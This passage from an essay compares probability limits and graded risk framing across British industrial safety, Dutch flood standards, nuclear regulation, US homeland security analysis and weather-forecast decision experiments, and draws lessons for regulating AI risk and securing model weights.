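HSE uses a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. At the limit, accidents that kill exactly 50 people and accidents that kill exactly 500 then have the same expected number of deaths, so the line includes no extra aversion to large disasters. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants have used a slope of −2, which requires the larger accident to be a hundred times as rare and so allows only a tenth as many expected deaths from it.

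HSE guidance sets a second line a hundred times lower, below which risks are broadly acceptable. For an accident that kills 20 people, the upper line is at 1 in 2,000 and the lower at 1 in 200,000. The explosion in HSE's example, at 1 in 100,000, is just above the lower line, in the middle region where the operator has to weigh costs.

HSE took its fixed point from a political judgment about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the dangers, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that a criterion based on that case may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

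### Dutch dikes

In 1953 a North Sea storm surge broke through Dutch dikes and killed more than 1,800 people. The government appointed a committee to plan better defences, and the mathematician David van Dantzig calculated how high the dikes should be. He published the method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

In its simplest form, raising a dike by $X$ metres costs $k$ per metre and lowers the yearly chance of a flood from $p_0$ to $p_0e^{-\alpha X}$. If a flood would cost $V$ and the interest rate is $\delta$, all future losses together have an expected present value of $p_0Ve^{-\alpha X}/\delta$. Van Dantzig looked for the height that minimises building cost plus expected loss:

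$$kX + \frac{p_0 V e^{-\alpha X}}{\delta}$$

At the best height, one more centimetre would cost as much as it saved, which gives

$$X^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(\frac{\alpha p_0 V}{\delta k}\right)$$

Suppose the chance of a flood is now 1 in 250 a year, and each extra metre of dike makes a flood ten times rarer. A flood would cost 20 billion guilders, each extra metre costs 40 million, and the interest rate is 2 per cent. The dike should then be raised by about 2.4 metres, which would reduce the chance of a flood to about 1 in 58,000 a year. If a flood cost twice as much, the best dike would be only 30 centimetres higher.

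Even a large mistake about the damage therefore changes the recommended dike height very little. A mistake about how much rarer floods become with each metre of height matters more. If each metre made a flood only five times rarer, the chance of a flood with the 2.4-metre increase would be about 1 in 11,000. Van Dantzig had decades of water-level records, but he had to extrapolate from them to storms that nobody had measured.

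Since 2017, Dutch law has set standards for major dikes by combining a cost-benefit analysis with a minimum level of protection for each person. By 2050, nobody who lives behind one of these dikes should face a yearly chance of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000. Engineers use this limit to calculate how likely a flood may be. If half the residents of a village would get out in time, and a flood would kill 1 per cent of those who remained, the yearly chance of a flood may be at most 1 in 500. The cost-benefit analysis gives another figure for the same stretch of dike, and the stricter of the two generally becomes the standard, with adjustments where a flood could kill a large group at once. A poor village therefore gets the minimum protection even if its property wouldn't justify the expense, and a city gets more because a flood there would destroy so much.

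British operators judge what is reasonable case by case. The Dutch made that judgment in advance for each stretch of dike and wrote the results into law, so local water authorities don't have to argue about it. The law sets two values for each stretch. When a dike no longer meets the stricter one, the authority starts planning the work, which leaves time to finish before the dike reaches the lower limit.

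In 2008 a second committee recommended making all the flood standards at least ten times stricter. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam et al., 2014) applied the cost-benefit test and found that higher standards were worth their cost in only three regions. The paper estimated that its plan would save about €7.8 billion compared with the committee's. That is a model's estimate, but it suggests how much a uniform threshold can cost when the value of what it protects varies from place to place.

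### Whether the middle region works

The British middle region has attracted strong criticism in the nuclear industry. The economist John Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on the industry's regulation, argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that the duty to reduce risk sometimes works as a ratchet, with operators and inspectors pursuing ever lower risks without considering whether the next reduction is reasonable.

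His clearest example is a radiation dose. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, converted the lower line into a dose by assuming that each sievert adds 5 per cent to a person's chance of dying of cancer:

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.05 \text{ per sievert}} = 0.00002 \text{ sieverts} = 0.02 \text{ millisieverts}$$

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. ONR uses the 0.02 figure to mark where inspectors should stop spending time on a safety case. But it also says such figures reflect modern standards and expectations, and Fingleton finds that both operators and inspectors treat them as targets. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the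 risk had barely changed. Operators who do better than a target can therefore end up with a stricter one.

Fingleton also describes an advanced boiling water reactor whose designers added expensive filters during the British approval process. The filters cut emissions by about a ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 millisievert, the improvement is worth about a penny a year for each person exposed, based on HSE figures that count a death from cancer double. In another dispute over the same reactor, some inspectors cited Sizewell B's limit on how high spent fuel may be lifted, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have required a structure 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design.

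A calculation might have ended both arguments early, but Fingleton reports that most operators defend their decisions qualitatively and rarely use cost-benefit analysis. They often find it easier to add a safeguard than to argue with an inspector. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue about earthquake protection for a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

This evidence comes mainly from people who wanted change. The government had asked for faster and cheaper nuclear projects, and the review gives no references for its case studies, partly so that witnesses could speak openly. It is also hard to count the accidents that seemingly excessive precautions have prevented. However, the regulator agrees with the review on at least part of the problem. ONR (2025) told the taskforce that challenge is a necessary part of a healthy system, and that it was looking for ways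 to make operators confident that it welcomes objections.

Stanley and colleagues warn that some chemical companies set risk targets that are too lenient and leave a process without enough protection, while others buy expensive safety systems they don't need.

In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government agreed that the nuclear sector had come to interpret the rules too cautiously. It kept HSE's framework and the legal dose limits, and promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law. Fingleton had gone further and proposed that any risk at or below the lower line should count as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons to the contrary. People misuse the lower line as a target, and his remedy would make it more like a true threshold. This is sensible if operators overspend mainly because they don't know where they may stop, but it would also remove most of the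 pressure to make cheap improvements below the line.

### The conditions for numerical limits, and AI

These regimes depend on failure data. HSE warns analysts that a small sample of accidents can mislead, that a long record may include accidents that happened under different conditions, and that past rates may not hold as technology changes. Even so, engineers can count how often valves and pumps fail and use those figures to estimate the likelihood of an explosion that has never happened. AI developers have no tested way to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe like this.

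Numerical limits also work best when the technology is stable. A good design for a machine guard stays good for years, which gives inspectors time to learn what works. AI models change much faster, and SecureBio found that their behaviour can shift even after release. Deliberate attackers also search for the weakest point in a defence, unlike the floods that dikes are built to stop.

A limit is also only as reliable as the people who check it. British nuclear operators make the safety case for their own plants, but ONR can shut a plant down. Critics worry that the current reforms could weaken ONR's independence, and in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers ask how much of it may be lost. The government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. According to ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*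 (2026), sponsorship of the regulator was to pass on 1 August 2026 from the work and pensions department to the energy department, which also promotes nuclear power.

AI developers mostly write their own limits and judge whether they have met them, so they are much further from meeting this condition than the nuclear industry is. Governments could also meet this condition sooner than the others, because they can create a regulator without waiting for decades of accident data.

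Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has a procedure for hazards that nobody can measure well. Its analysts construct credible scenarios, from a likely worst case to the worst possible one, and give more weight to the consequences as the uncertainty grows. For example, they may assume that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer and control it accordingly. In rare cases Britain bans a hazard outright. It has prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, since 1967 because exposure would be so hard for employers to control. Working from scenarios suits AI better than a precise probability limit, but regulators still have to decide which scenarios are credible.

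Anyone who proposes similar tiers for AI also has to decide how to treat the largest disasters. If a technology had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be exactly at HSE's limit for the public. Extending HSE's F-N line to eight billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. This second limit is 80 million times stricter, and no test could show that a model met it. HSE never meant its line for such cases, so regulators can't use the figures for factories to settle what chance of extinction is tolerable.

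The duty to reduce risk is easier to transfer, because a developer can often apply it with only a rough idea of the probability. Suppose a safeguard costs \$1 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost \$10 billion. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the safeguard is worth buying if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 5,000. With a disproportion factor of ten, that threshold falls to 1 in 50,000. Experts whose estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 would all have to recommend the safeguard under the British rule, but they would disagree about whether the company was within a limit of 1 in 1,000. Holding back a useful model costs far more than this safeguard, though, and the break-even probability for that decision could easily fall in the range where the experts disagree.

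## When the danger is a deliberate attacker

Attackers, unlike floods, often study a target before they strike. If a government strengthens one site, terrorists may choose another, so the probability of an attack on each site depends on the decision that the estimate is supposed to inform. This is a problem for graded framing, because analysts need a probability before they can calculate an expected loss.

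### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, has based much of its analysis on a formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Threat} \times \text{Vulnerability} \times \text{Consequence}$$

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack would succeed, and consequence is the loss if it did. Multiplying them gives the expected loss.

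Suppose a city expects one attack this year, on either its railway station or its stadium. Analysts put the chance at 80 per cent for the station and 20 per cent for the stadium. An attack on either would have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful one would kill 1,000 people at the station or 900 at the stadium. By the formula, the risk is 400 deaths at the station and 90 at the stadium. The city can afford 100 extra guards. Sending all of them to one site would cut the chance that an attack there succeeds from 50 to 10 per cent. Sending half would cut it to 30 per cent.

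| Guards | Expected deaths by the formula | Expected deaths if attackers choose after seeing the guards |
|---|---|---|
| All at the station | 170 | 450 |
| Half at each site | 294 | 300 |
| All at the stadium | 418 | 500 |

An analyst who uses the formula would send all the guards to the station and expect to prevent about two-thirds of the deaths. But attackers who want to kill as many people as possible would then go to the stadium, where they could expect to kill 450 people instead of 100. The city would have spent its whole budget to reduce the expected toll from 490 to 450. Updating the estimates after an attack on the stadium wouldn't help much, because moving all the guards there would leave the station unguarded again.

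The city does best with 54 guards at the station and 46 at the stadium. An attack on either would then kill about 284 people on average, so attackers would gain nothing by switching targets.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, recommends a method that leads to this answer. The defender works out how attackers would respond to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the least harmful response. If $g$ is the way the city divides its guards, and $V_i(g)$ and $C_i$ are the vulnerability and consequence at site $i$, the city solves

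$$\min_g \; \max_i \; V_i(g)\,C_i$$

This is still graded framing, but it no longer treats the attackers' choice as fixed.

The correction matters more when attackers can easily move. If they cannot change their plans, the original 80 and 20 per cent still apply. If we are unsure whether they can, sending all the guards to the station remains the best choice as long as the chance that they will move is below about 41 per cent. The chance may well be lower than that for a group that has spent months preparing to attack one building, but it is probably higher for a hacker who can try another company's network in an afternoon.

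Attackers can also choose when to attack. Suppose a gate is poorly guarded on half of all days, when an attack would have a 90 per cent chance of success, and well guarded on the rest, when it would have a 10 per cent chance. The average vulnerability is 50 per cent, but attackers who watch the gate and wait for a poorly guarded day will succeed 90 per cent of the time. One of the faults Cox lists is that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations like this. He also objects that analysts can't use its scores to work out how best to divide a budget.

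Estimates of how likely each attack is can become wrong if attackers learn them. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who know the ranking might avoid the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too difficult. They would choose the third, so the top two would have no chance of happening. Other attackers might trust the experts and choose whichever attack the experts ranked as most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would be just as accurate.

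Secrecy doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or the deaths from each to 200,000. The attackers would seem likely to choose B, but if they can find out beforehand whether it would work, they will switch to A the 40 per cent of the time that it wouldn't. Defending against B alone would then save 540,000 lives on average, while defending against both plans would save 576,000.

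Brown and Cox are replying to Ezell and colleagues, who defended the formula and saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems. Analysts can assign a probability to what a terrorist will do, as Ezell and colleagues say, but it is a mistake to keep using the same probability after the defences change.

At Congress's request, the National Research Council independently assessed the department's methods. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts the formula as a way to break risk into parts but finds it inadequate for calculating the risk of terrorism. The committee thought the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were near the state of the art, because analysts had extensive data and could compare predictions with what happened. It found none of the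 methods for other risks adequate yet to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. It recommended that the department consider replacing fixed attack probabilities with models of how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

The agency that distributes security grants instead cut the weight it gave to threat estimates in some of its programmes from 0.20 to 0.10, so that its priorities would depend less on guesses about terrorists' tactics. This protects against bad guesses, but officials also make less use of good intelligence when they have it.

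### How many attacks a measure must prevent

Analysts who can't estimate the probability of an attack can use *break-even analysis*. They calculate how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to repay its cost, then judge whether that number is plausible. The research organisation RAND applied this method to a rule on identity documents at American land borders because the available data and methods could not support a full cost-benefit analysis.

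The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to the whole increase in American domestic security spending after 2001. If a measure costs $K$ a year, a successful attack would cost $L$, and the measure removes a fraction $r$ of the risk, it breaks even when the yearly number of attacks that would otherwise succeed is

$$N = \frac{K}{L\,r}$$

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, put the increase at \$75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45 per cent of the original risk. For attacks that would each cost \$100 million, which they consider a high figure for a small successful attack, the result is

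$$N = \frac{75{,}000 \text{ million}}{100 \text{ million} \times 0.45} \approx 1{,}667$$

or more than four attacks a day. Attacks on the scale of the London bombings of 2005, with losses of up to \$5 billion, would have to number about 33 a year.

This does not require a precise forecast, because someone who expects two small attacks a year without the new spending and someone who expects two hundred can agree that there would not be 1,667. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) makes a similar calculation with lives. At \$15 million per life, spending of \$72 billion would have to prevent 4,800 deaths a year to be worthwhile. Islamist extremists had killed about seven people a year in the United States since the 2001 attacks.

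One objection is that the toll was low because the security worked. Mueller and Stewart answer that, to justify current efforts by the usual standards of acceptable risk, the measures would have to prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year. They say the plots exposed since 2001 would have killed far fewer even if all had succeeded. This is persuasive about known plots, but it can't show how many people were deterred from planning an attack at all.

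The result also depends heavily on the worst case. A nuclear explosion in central Manhattan might cost \$5 trillion, and preventing one every 30 years, a yearly chance of about 3 per cent, would justify all the extra spending. We can learn little from the record of small bombings about whether the true chance is 3 per cent or 0.003 per cent, so break-even analysis is much better at settling arguments over ordinary attacks than over catastrophic ones. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money specifically on preventing it. They are right that a nuclear threat can't justify guards at every office building, but a government would still need some idea of the probability to decide how much to spend on preventing a nuclear attack.

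Critics also object to comparing terrorism with everyday hazards. In a later article about terrorism and bathtub accidents, Mueller and Stewart list several of these objections, including that terrorism undermines trust within a society and that bathtubs, unlike terrorists, provide benefits. The loss of trust would increase $L$. But even if fear and distrust made a \$100 million attack ten times as costly, the new spending would still have to prevent about 167 such attacks a year.

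Analysts need something to compare a break-even number with. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has defended the method, suggests using the benefits of other regulations as benchmarks, such as the value agencies put on a life. This helps when analysts know how many lives are at stake but not their value in money, though it helps less when they don't know how often attacks would happen.

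The method also doesn't solve the problem of attackers who switch targets. With all the guards at the station, the formula gives a 65 per cent reduction in risk, but the true reduction for the city is 8 per cent. An analyst who used the first figure for $r$ would get a break-even number eight times too low. Mueller and Stewart's assumption of 45 per cent covers the whole country and was meant to be generous, so this problem matters less for their total than for an assessment of one building.

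### A defined attacker

Nuclear regulators can specify an attacker instead of estimating how likely an attack is. A *design basis threat* describes the adversaries that a site must be able to withstand, including their numbers, weapons, skills and help from insiders. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version for power plants includes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die, armed with automatic weapons and vehicle bombs, and possibly helped by an insider. The Commission keeps the details secret so that attackers can't plan a force just large enough to overcome the guards. It tests each plant's guards with a mock attack at least once every three years.

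This is threshold framing because a plant meets the standard if it can defeat the specified attackers. Its operator doesn't have to estimate how likely such an attack is. The accident limits in the British framework, by contrast, are probabilities.

A common standard also gives attackers less reason to switch targets. If the station and the stadium both had to withstand the same group, that group would gain nothing by moving from one to the other. But it could still attack a shopping centre, and a city can't protect every crowded place to that level. The approach therefore suits a small number of sites that hold something attackers can't easily find elsewhere, such as plutonium.

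Someone still has to decide how strong an attacker the standard should assume, and cost can affect that decision. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had removed some weapons from a draft of its standard after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors said this made the standard appear to be based on what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than on the threat itself. The Commission also doesn't require plants to withstand attacks by enemy states, leaving that defense to the government. A plant can therefore meet its standard and remain vulnerable to a stronger attacker, which is reasonable only if someone else has prepared for that attacker.

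The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a "graded approach", in which countries scale protection to the harm that theft or sabotage could cause. For theft, it sorts nuclear material into three categories. Two kilograms or more of fresh plutonium is in Category I, more than 500 grams but less than two kilograms is in Category II, and smaller amounts down to 15 grams are in Category III. It recommends that operators keep Category III material in an area with limited access, Category II material in a protected area with barriers and intruder detection, and Category I material in an inner area within a protected area.

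Although the IAEA calls its approach "graded", it consists of several thresholds. An operator with 1.9 kilograms of plutonium faces lighter requirements than one with 2.0, although a thief would find the two amounts almost equally useful. But the approach requires more protection where a theft would have worse consequences, and nobody has to estimate how likely a theft is.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers by the most capable attackers that a developer could probably stop. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's filters.

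| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to \$1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to \$10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to \$1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to \$10 million |
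| 5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to \$1 billion |

The levels make a vague promise of "strong security" much more specific. Outsiders can ask whether a developer could stop ten professionals with a million-dollar budget, and can hire such a team to test it. A realistic test is hardly possible at level 5. Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach that level, and that reaching it would probably take years and help from national security agencies.

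The levels don't show how much security a particular model needs. A model that could help people make a pandemic virus needs better protection than one that writes advertisements, even if the same hackers would like to steal both. A developer therefore needs something like the IAEA's scale of consequences as well as RAND's scale of attackers. It also has to consider its rivals' security, because if two companies have equally dangerous models and only one reaches level 4, a hostile state can steal the other's, just as the terrorists in the example can go to the stadium.

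### Requirements that only accumulate

Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, has criticised binary claims on logical grounds in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). People can show that a system is insecure by breaking into it, but they can't show that it is secure, because someone may break in tomorrow.

A claim that a security measure is *sufficient* means that anyone who uses it will be safe. A single successful attack on someone who uses the measure refutes that claim. A claim that a measure is *necessary* means that anyone who doesn't use it is insecure. Refuting this would require finding a system that is secure without the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but someone who believes that longer passwords are necessary can always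 answer that the break-in hasn't happened yet.

New attacks can therefore add measures to the list of requirements, but no observation can remove one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with passwords of moderate strength, a user would have to remember 4,525 random bits (4,000 for the passwords and 525 for which account each belongs to), which is like memorising pi to 1,362 places. Using a different password for each account is sufficient to stop a thief who has one password from opening the other accounts, but people who mistakenly treat it as necessary end up demanding something impossible.

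*Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a more hopeful account, in which security claims, like scientific theories, improve as people find counterexamples. This describes well how engineers correct a claim that their defences are sufficient. It doesn't remove Herley's difficulty, because no one could observe a counterexample to a claim that a defence is necessary.

Switching to graded claims doesn't by itself solve the problem. Suppose an expert says only that changing passwords regularly improves security, and a study finds no difference between people who do and people who don't. The expert can reply that the measure is a backup for when other defences fail, just as lifeboats make no difference until a ship sinks. The expert can also reply that attackers may have found an easier route for now, or that the attack may be too rare for the study to detect. Herley accepts that any of these replies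 may be true. But if the expert never says what result would count against the measure, the graded claim is as hard to refute as the binary one.

Herley's solution is for experts to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. For example, an expert could claim that after criminals publish a list of stolen passwords, people who reused theirs will lose more of their other accounts than people who didn't. The claim is wrong if both groups lose the same number, or if those who reused passwords lose fewer. Experts could also compare the sizes of such effects and drop the measures that do least. Without this evidence, they have little but their own judgment to rank measures by. In a survey Herley cites, 231 computer security experts varied greatly in how much importance they gave to different pieces of advice.

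A design basis threat partly meets Herley's demand because it states the conditions. If an operator claims that only a certain barrier can stop the specified truck bomb, engineers can test a cheaper one, but they have no similar test for whether the plant needed to prepare for that bomb. If no truck comes, the barrier may have deterred an attack or been unnecessary. Regulators who use a fixed attacker therefore need some other reason, such as intelligence or cost, to remove weapons from the description, or it may only get longer.

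### One weak point

Security specialists have a good argument against valuing each improvement separately. Herley quotes a textbook rule, the "principle of easiest penetration", which says that an intruder must be expected to use any available means of getting in. Suppose a building has four doors. An intruder who tries any one of the first three gets in 5 per cent of the time, and one who tries the fourth gets in 90 per cent of the time. If intruders know this, they will choose the fourth door, so the building's vulnerability is 90 per cent, and making the other three perfect would not reduce it. On this view, partial security is often worthless, and it makes sense to set a requirement that every door must meet.

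The example supports focusing on the weakest door, but it doesn't support the binary view. If the owner improves the fourth door so that intruders succeed 50 per cent of the time, the building's vulnerability falls from 90 to 50 per cent, which is a large gain even though the door is still weak. The degree of vulnerability matters, but it must be measured for the whole building, and an owner who adds up the improvements to each door will miscalculate how much safer the building has become.

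Defences can also be arranged in layers. If an intruder has to get through three doors in a row, and each independently stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in eight succeeds. If one door is weak, the other two still stop most attempts. But layers fail together when they share a fault, such as a single key that opens all three doors.

The principle also assumes that attackers can easily find and exploit the weak point. Herley objects that adapting is "seldom cost-free" for attackers, and he thinks realistic limits on their knowledge and money make probabilities very useful in practice. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people has little reason to study one person's defences, so a modest improvement may be enough to protect that person. A state that wants one company's model weights, however, has strong reason to keep looking for a weakness in that company's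 defences.

Small weaknesses also add up over repeated attempts, as small risks do over many releases, unless guards catch the intruder after the first failure. So a developer that can't undo a theft and may not notice failed attempts has good reason to bring every route to the weights up to a minimum standard before spending more on routes that are already strong.

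## How people decide with categories and with probabilities

A manager who hears that a risk is "high" may act differently from one who hears that its probability is 4 per cent. Psychologists have compared messages like these in experiments about weather, where the probabilities are reliable enough for researchers to judge who decided well.

### Salting the roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, studied how people decide whether to treat roads against ice. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the task in detail. In it, 304 psychology students at the University of Washington each managed a town's roads for 120 imaginary winter nights. Salting the roads cost \$1,000 a night. Leaving them unsalted cost \$6,000 if it froze and nothing otherwise. Salting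 therefore saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17 per cent.

Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and one group saw nothing else. Another group also saw the probability of freezing, and another saw that probability as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 days like this. The last group got a computer's advice on whether to salt the roads. The advice was based on the true probability and the correct cut-off, so anyone who always followed it would have made the best decision every night.

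The table covers the 150 participants who received the more accurate forecasts first. The extra cost is how much worse their decisions were, on average, than the best possible ones. The other two columns cover only nights when the chance of freezing was close to the cut-off.

| What participants saw | Extra cost per night | Roads left unsalted at 17–23% | Roads salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|
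| Forecast alone | \$330 | 51% | 30% |
| Forecast and advice | \$293 | 51% | 22% |
| Forecast and probability | \$223 | 65% | 10% |
| Forecast and frequency | \$205 | 54% | 21% |

Adding a probability cut the extra cost by about a third, a large effect of three-quarters of a standard deviation. The advice made no reliable difference, because people mostly ignored it. In a second experiment with 169 students, LeClerc explained to some of them how the computer calculated its advice and to others why following it would pay in the long run. Neither explanation made their decisions less costly or increased their trust.

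When the chance of freezing was around 20 per cent, people who saw probabilities did worse than people who saw only a temperature, because they left the roads unsalted more often. They evidently thought 20 per cent was too low to justify salting, although the penalty was six times the cost of salt. These mistakes cost little, since leaving the roads unsalted at 20 per cent costs \$1,200 on average and salting them costs \$1,000. The probabilities helped people at 45 per cent, where leaving the roads unsalted costs \$2,700 on average.

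The benefit also depended on the order of the forecasts. The other participants began with 60 nights on which the forecast errors were twice as large, and the format made no significant difference among them. Even after the forecasts improved, all four groups lost between \$165 and \$179 a night. The probabilities were sound throughout because they allowed for the larger errors in the less accurate forecasts, but starting with those forecasts apparently stopped people from using the probabilities well.

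In a third experiment, with 178 students, LeClerc gave some participants both the advice and a probability or frequency. They did much better than those who saw only the forecast. The figures don't support LeClerc's conclusion that the combination also made people more willing to act at low probabilities. On nights with a 17 to 23 per cent chance of freezing, the group with advice and a probability left the roads unsalted 60 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the group with only the forecast. No group saw a probability without advice, so the experiment can't show what the advice added.

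### False alarms

People may have ignored the computer because it so often advised salting on nights that turned out mild. One remedy is to warn only when the danger is greater. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) examined how false alarms affect the same kind of decision, and LeClerc's thesis reports the results for 354 participants. The penalty was now \$5,000, so the correct cut-off for salting was a 20 per cent chance of freezing. The computer advised salting at 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group, and half the participants who got advice also saw the probability.

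With the correct cut-off but no probability, participants' decisions cost an average of \$1,050 a night, compared with \$920 for the best possible decisions. Adding the probability reduced the average to \$991, removing nearly half of the avoidable cost. Participants also followed the advice more often. Their trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance.

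Raising the cut-off from 20 to 30 per cent had no significant effect on cost, trust or compliance, but this was a weak test of the remedy because the share of warnings that proved false fell only from 64 to 60 per cent. With a 10 per cent cut-off, the computer recommended salting on 56 of the 60 nights. Warnings that frequent give people almost no information, and the people who received them made no better decisions than those who got no advice.

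### One rare event

Most of these nights were routine. LeClerc also ran a version in which 286 participants faced one exceptional night, when the temperature might fall to 0°F (about −18°C), too cold for ordinary salt to work. Special salt cost \$2,000, and participants who didn't use it faced a \$12,000 penalty if the extreme cold arrived. Some people saw only the forecast temperature, some also saw a probability, and some saw how much higher the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many bought special salt.

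| Chance of extreme cold | Forecast alone | With the probability | With the odds compared with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 83% | 29% | 91% |

Each figure comes from only about 24 people, but the differences are large. Most people who read that the chance of extreme cold was 31 per cent took no special precautions, while most of those who read only that the expected temperature was 2°F protected the roads. The people who saw probabilities had made the best decisions on ordinary nights.

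On a night this cold, a sensible manager would have bought ordinary salt for \$1,000 anyway, so special salt cost only \$1,000 more and was worth buying whenever the chance of extreme cold was above about 8 per cent. By that calculation, special salt was the better choice in all four versions of the night, and the people who saw the odds came closest to choosing it. LeClerc instead considers special salt worthwhile only when the chance is above 17 per cent, and concludes that people who saw the odds overreacted to the 10 per cent chance.

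Officials who quote relative odds can mislead people when the absolute risk is tiny. A danger that grows from one in a billion to ten in a billion is ten times as likely but still negligible. LeClerc cites medical research in which relative figures led patients to take precautions they didn't need. An AI developer that reports only how many times more likely its model makes an attack could alarm people in the same way.

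### Rounding off forecasts

Categories can also discard information before anyone acts on it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. A total of 1,832 volunteers made the forecasts between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

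The researchers scored the forecasts by their squared error, known as the *Brier score*, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance to something that happens is wrong by 0.4 and scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the error is 0.6 and the score is 0.36. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the middle of a category and scored it again. With three equal categories, every forecast above 67 per cent became 83.3 per cent. The table shows how much rounding increased the error on the median question. *Superforecasters* are people who had finished in the top 2 per cent in some year of the tournament.

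| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 22% | 142% |
| Three | 7% | 55% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10% |
| Seven, with narrower ones at each end | 0.9% | 1.7% |

Sorting forecasts into two or three categories loses much of what forecasters know. Using seven loses little, especially if the lowest and highest are narrow, so the placement of the boundaries can matter as much as the number of categories. The official seven-category scale that American intelligence analysts have used since 2015 has narrow categories at both ends, including one for chances of up to 5 per cent.

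Most people are not good at telling apart the small probabilities that matter most for catastrophes. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts below about 14 per cent to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median error on these forecasts rose by 32 per cent. For forecasters as a whole, the median error fell slightly, although the average error rose. A distinction between 2 and 10 per cent is therefore worth keeping when it comes from an excellent forecaster, but may be worth little when it comes from an ordinary one.

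People can learn to make finer distinctions between probabilities. The project randomly assigned some participants to an hour of training in probability, and they could divide the probability scale more finely than the rest. So could participants it assigned to teams. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for forecasting skill.

These results probably understate the harm from rounding when the stakes are extreme. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. On average, this error worsens the Brier score by less than 0.0001. But if the catastrophe would cost \$10 billion, the error raises the estimate of the expected loss from \$1 million to \$100 million. Both probabilities would be in the lowest category of the official American scale.

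The study also has limits as a comparison of categories and numbers. Everyone in the tournament gave percentages, which the researchers rounded afterwards. People who had to choose between words from the start might have thought about the questions differently. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results are weak evidence about events decades away.

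### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate a hazard's probability and severity separately, then look up the combination in a coloured grid called a *risk matrix*. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that this method can rank hazards in the wrong order. He also noted that the grids were popular in fields from road building to counter-terrorism, although little research had tested whether they improved decisions.

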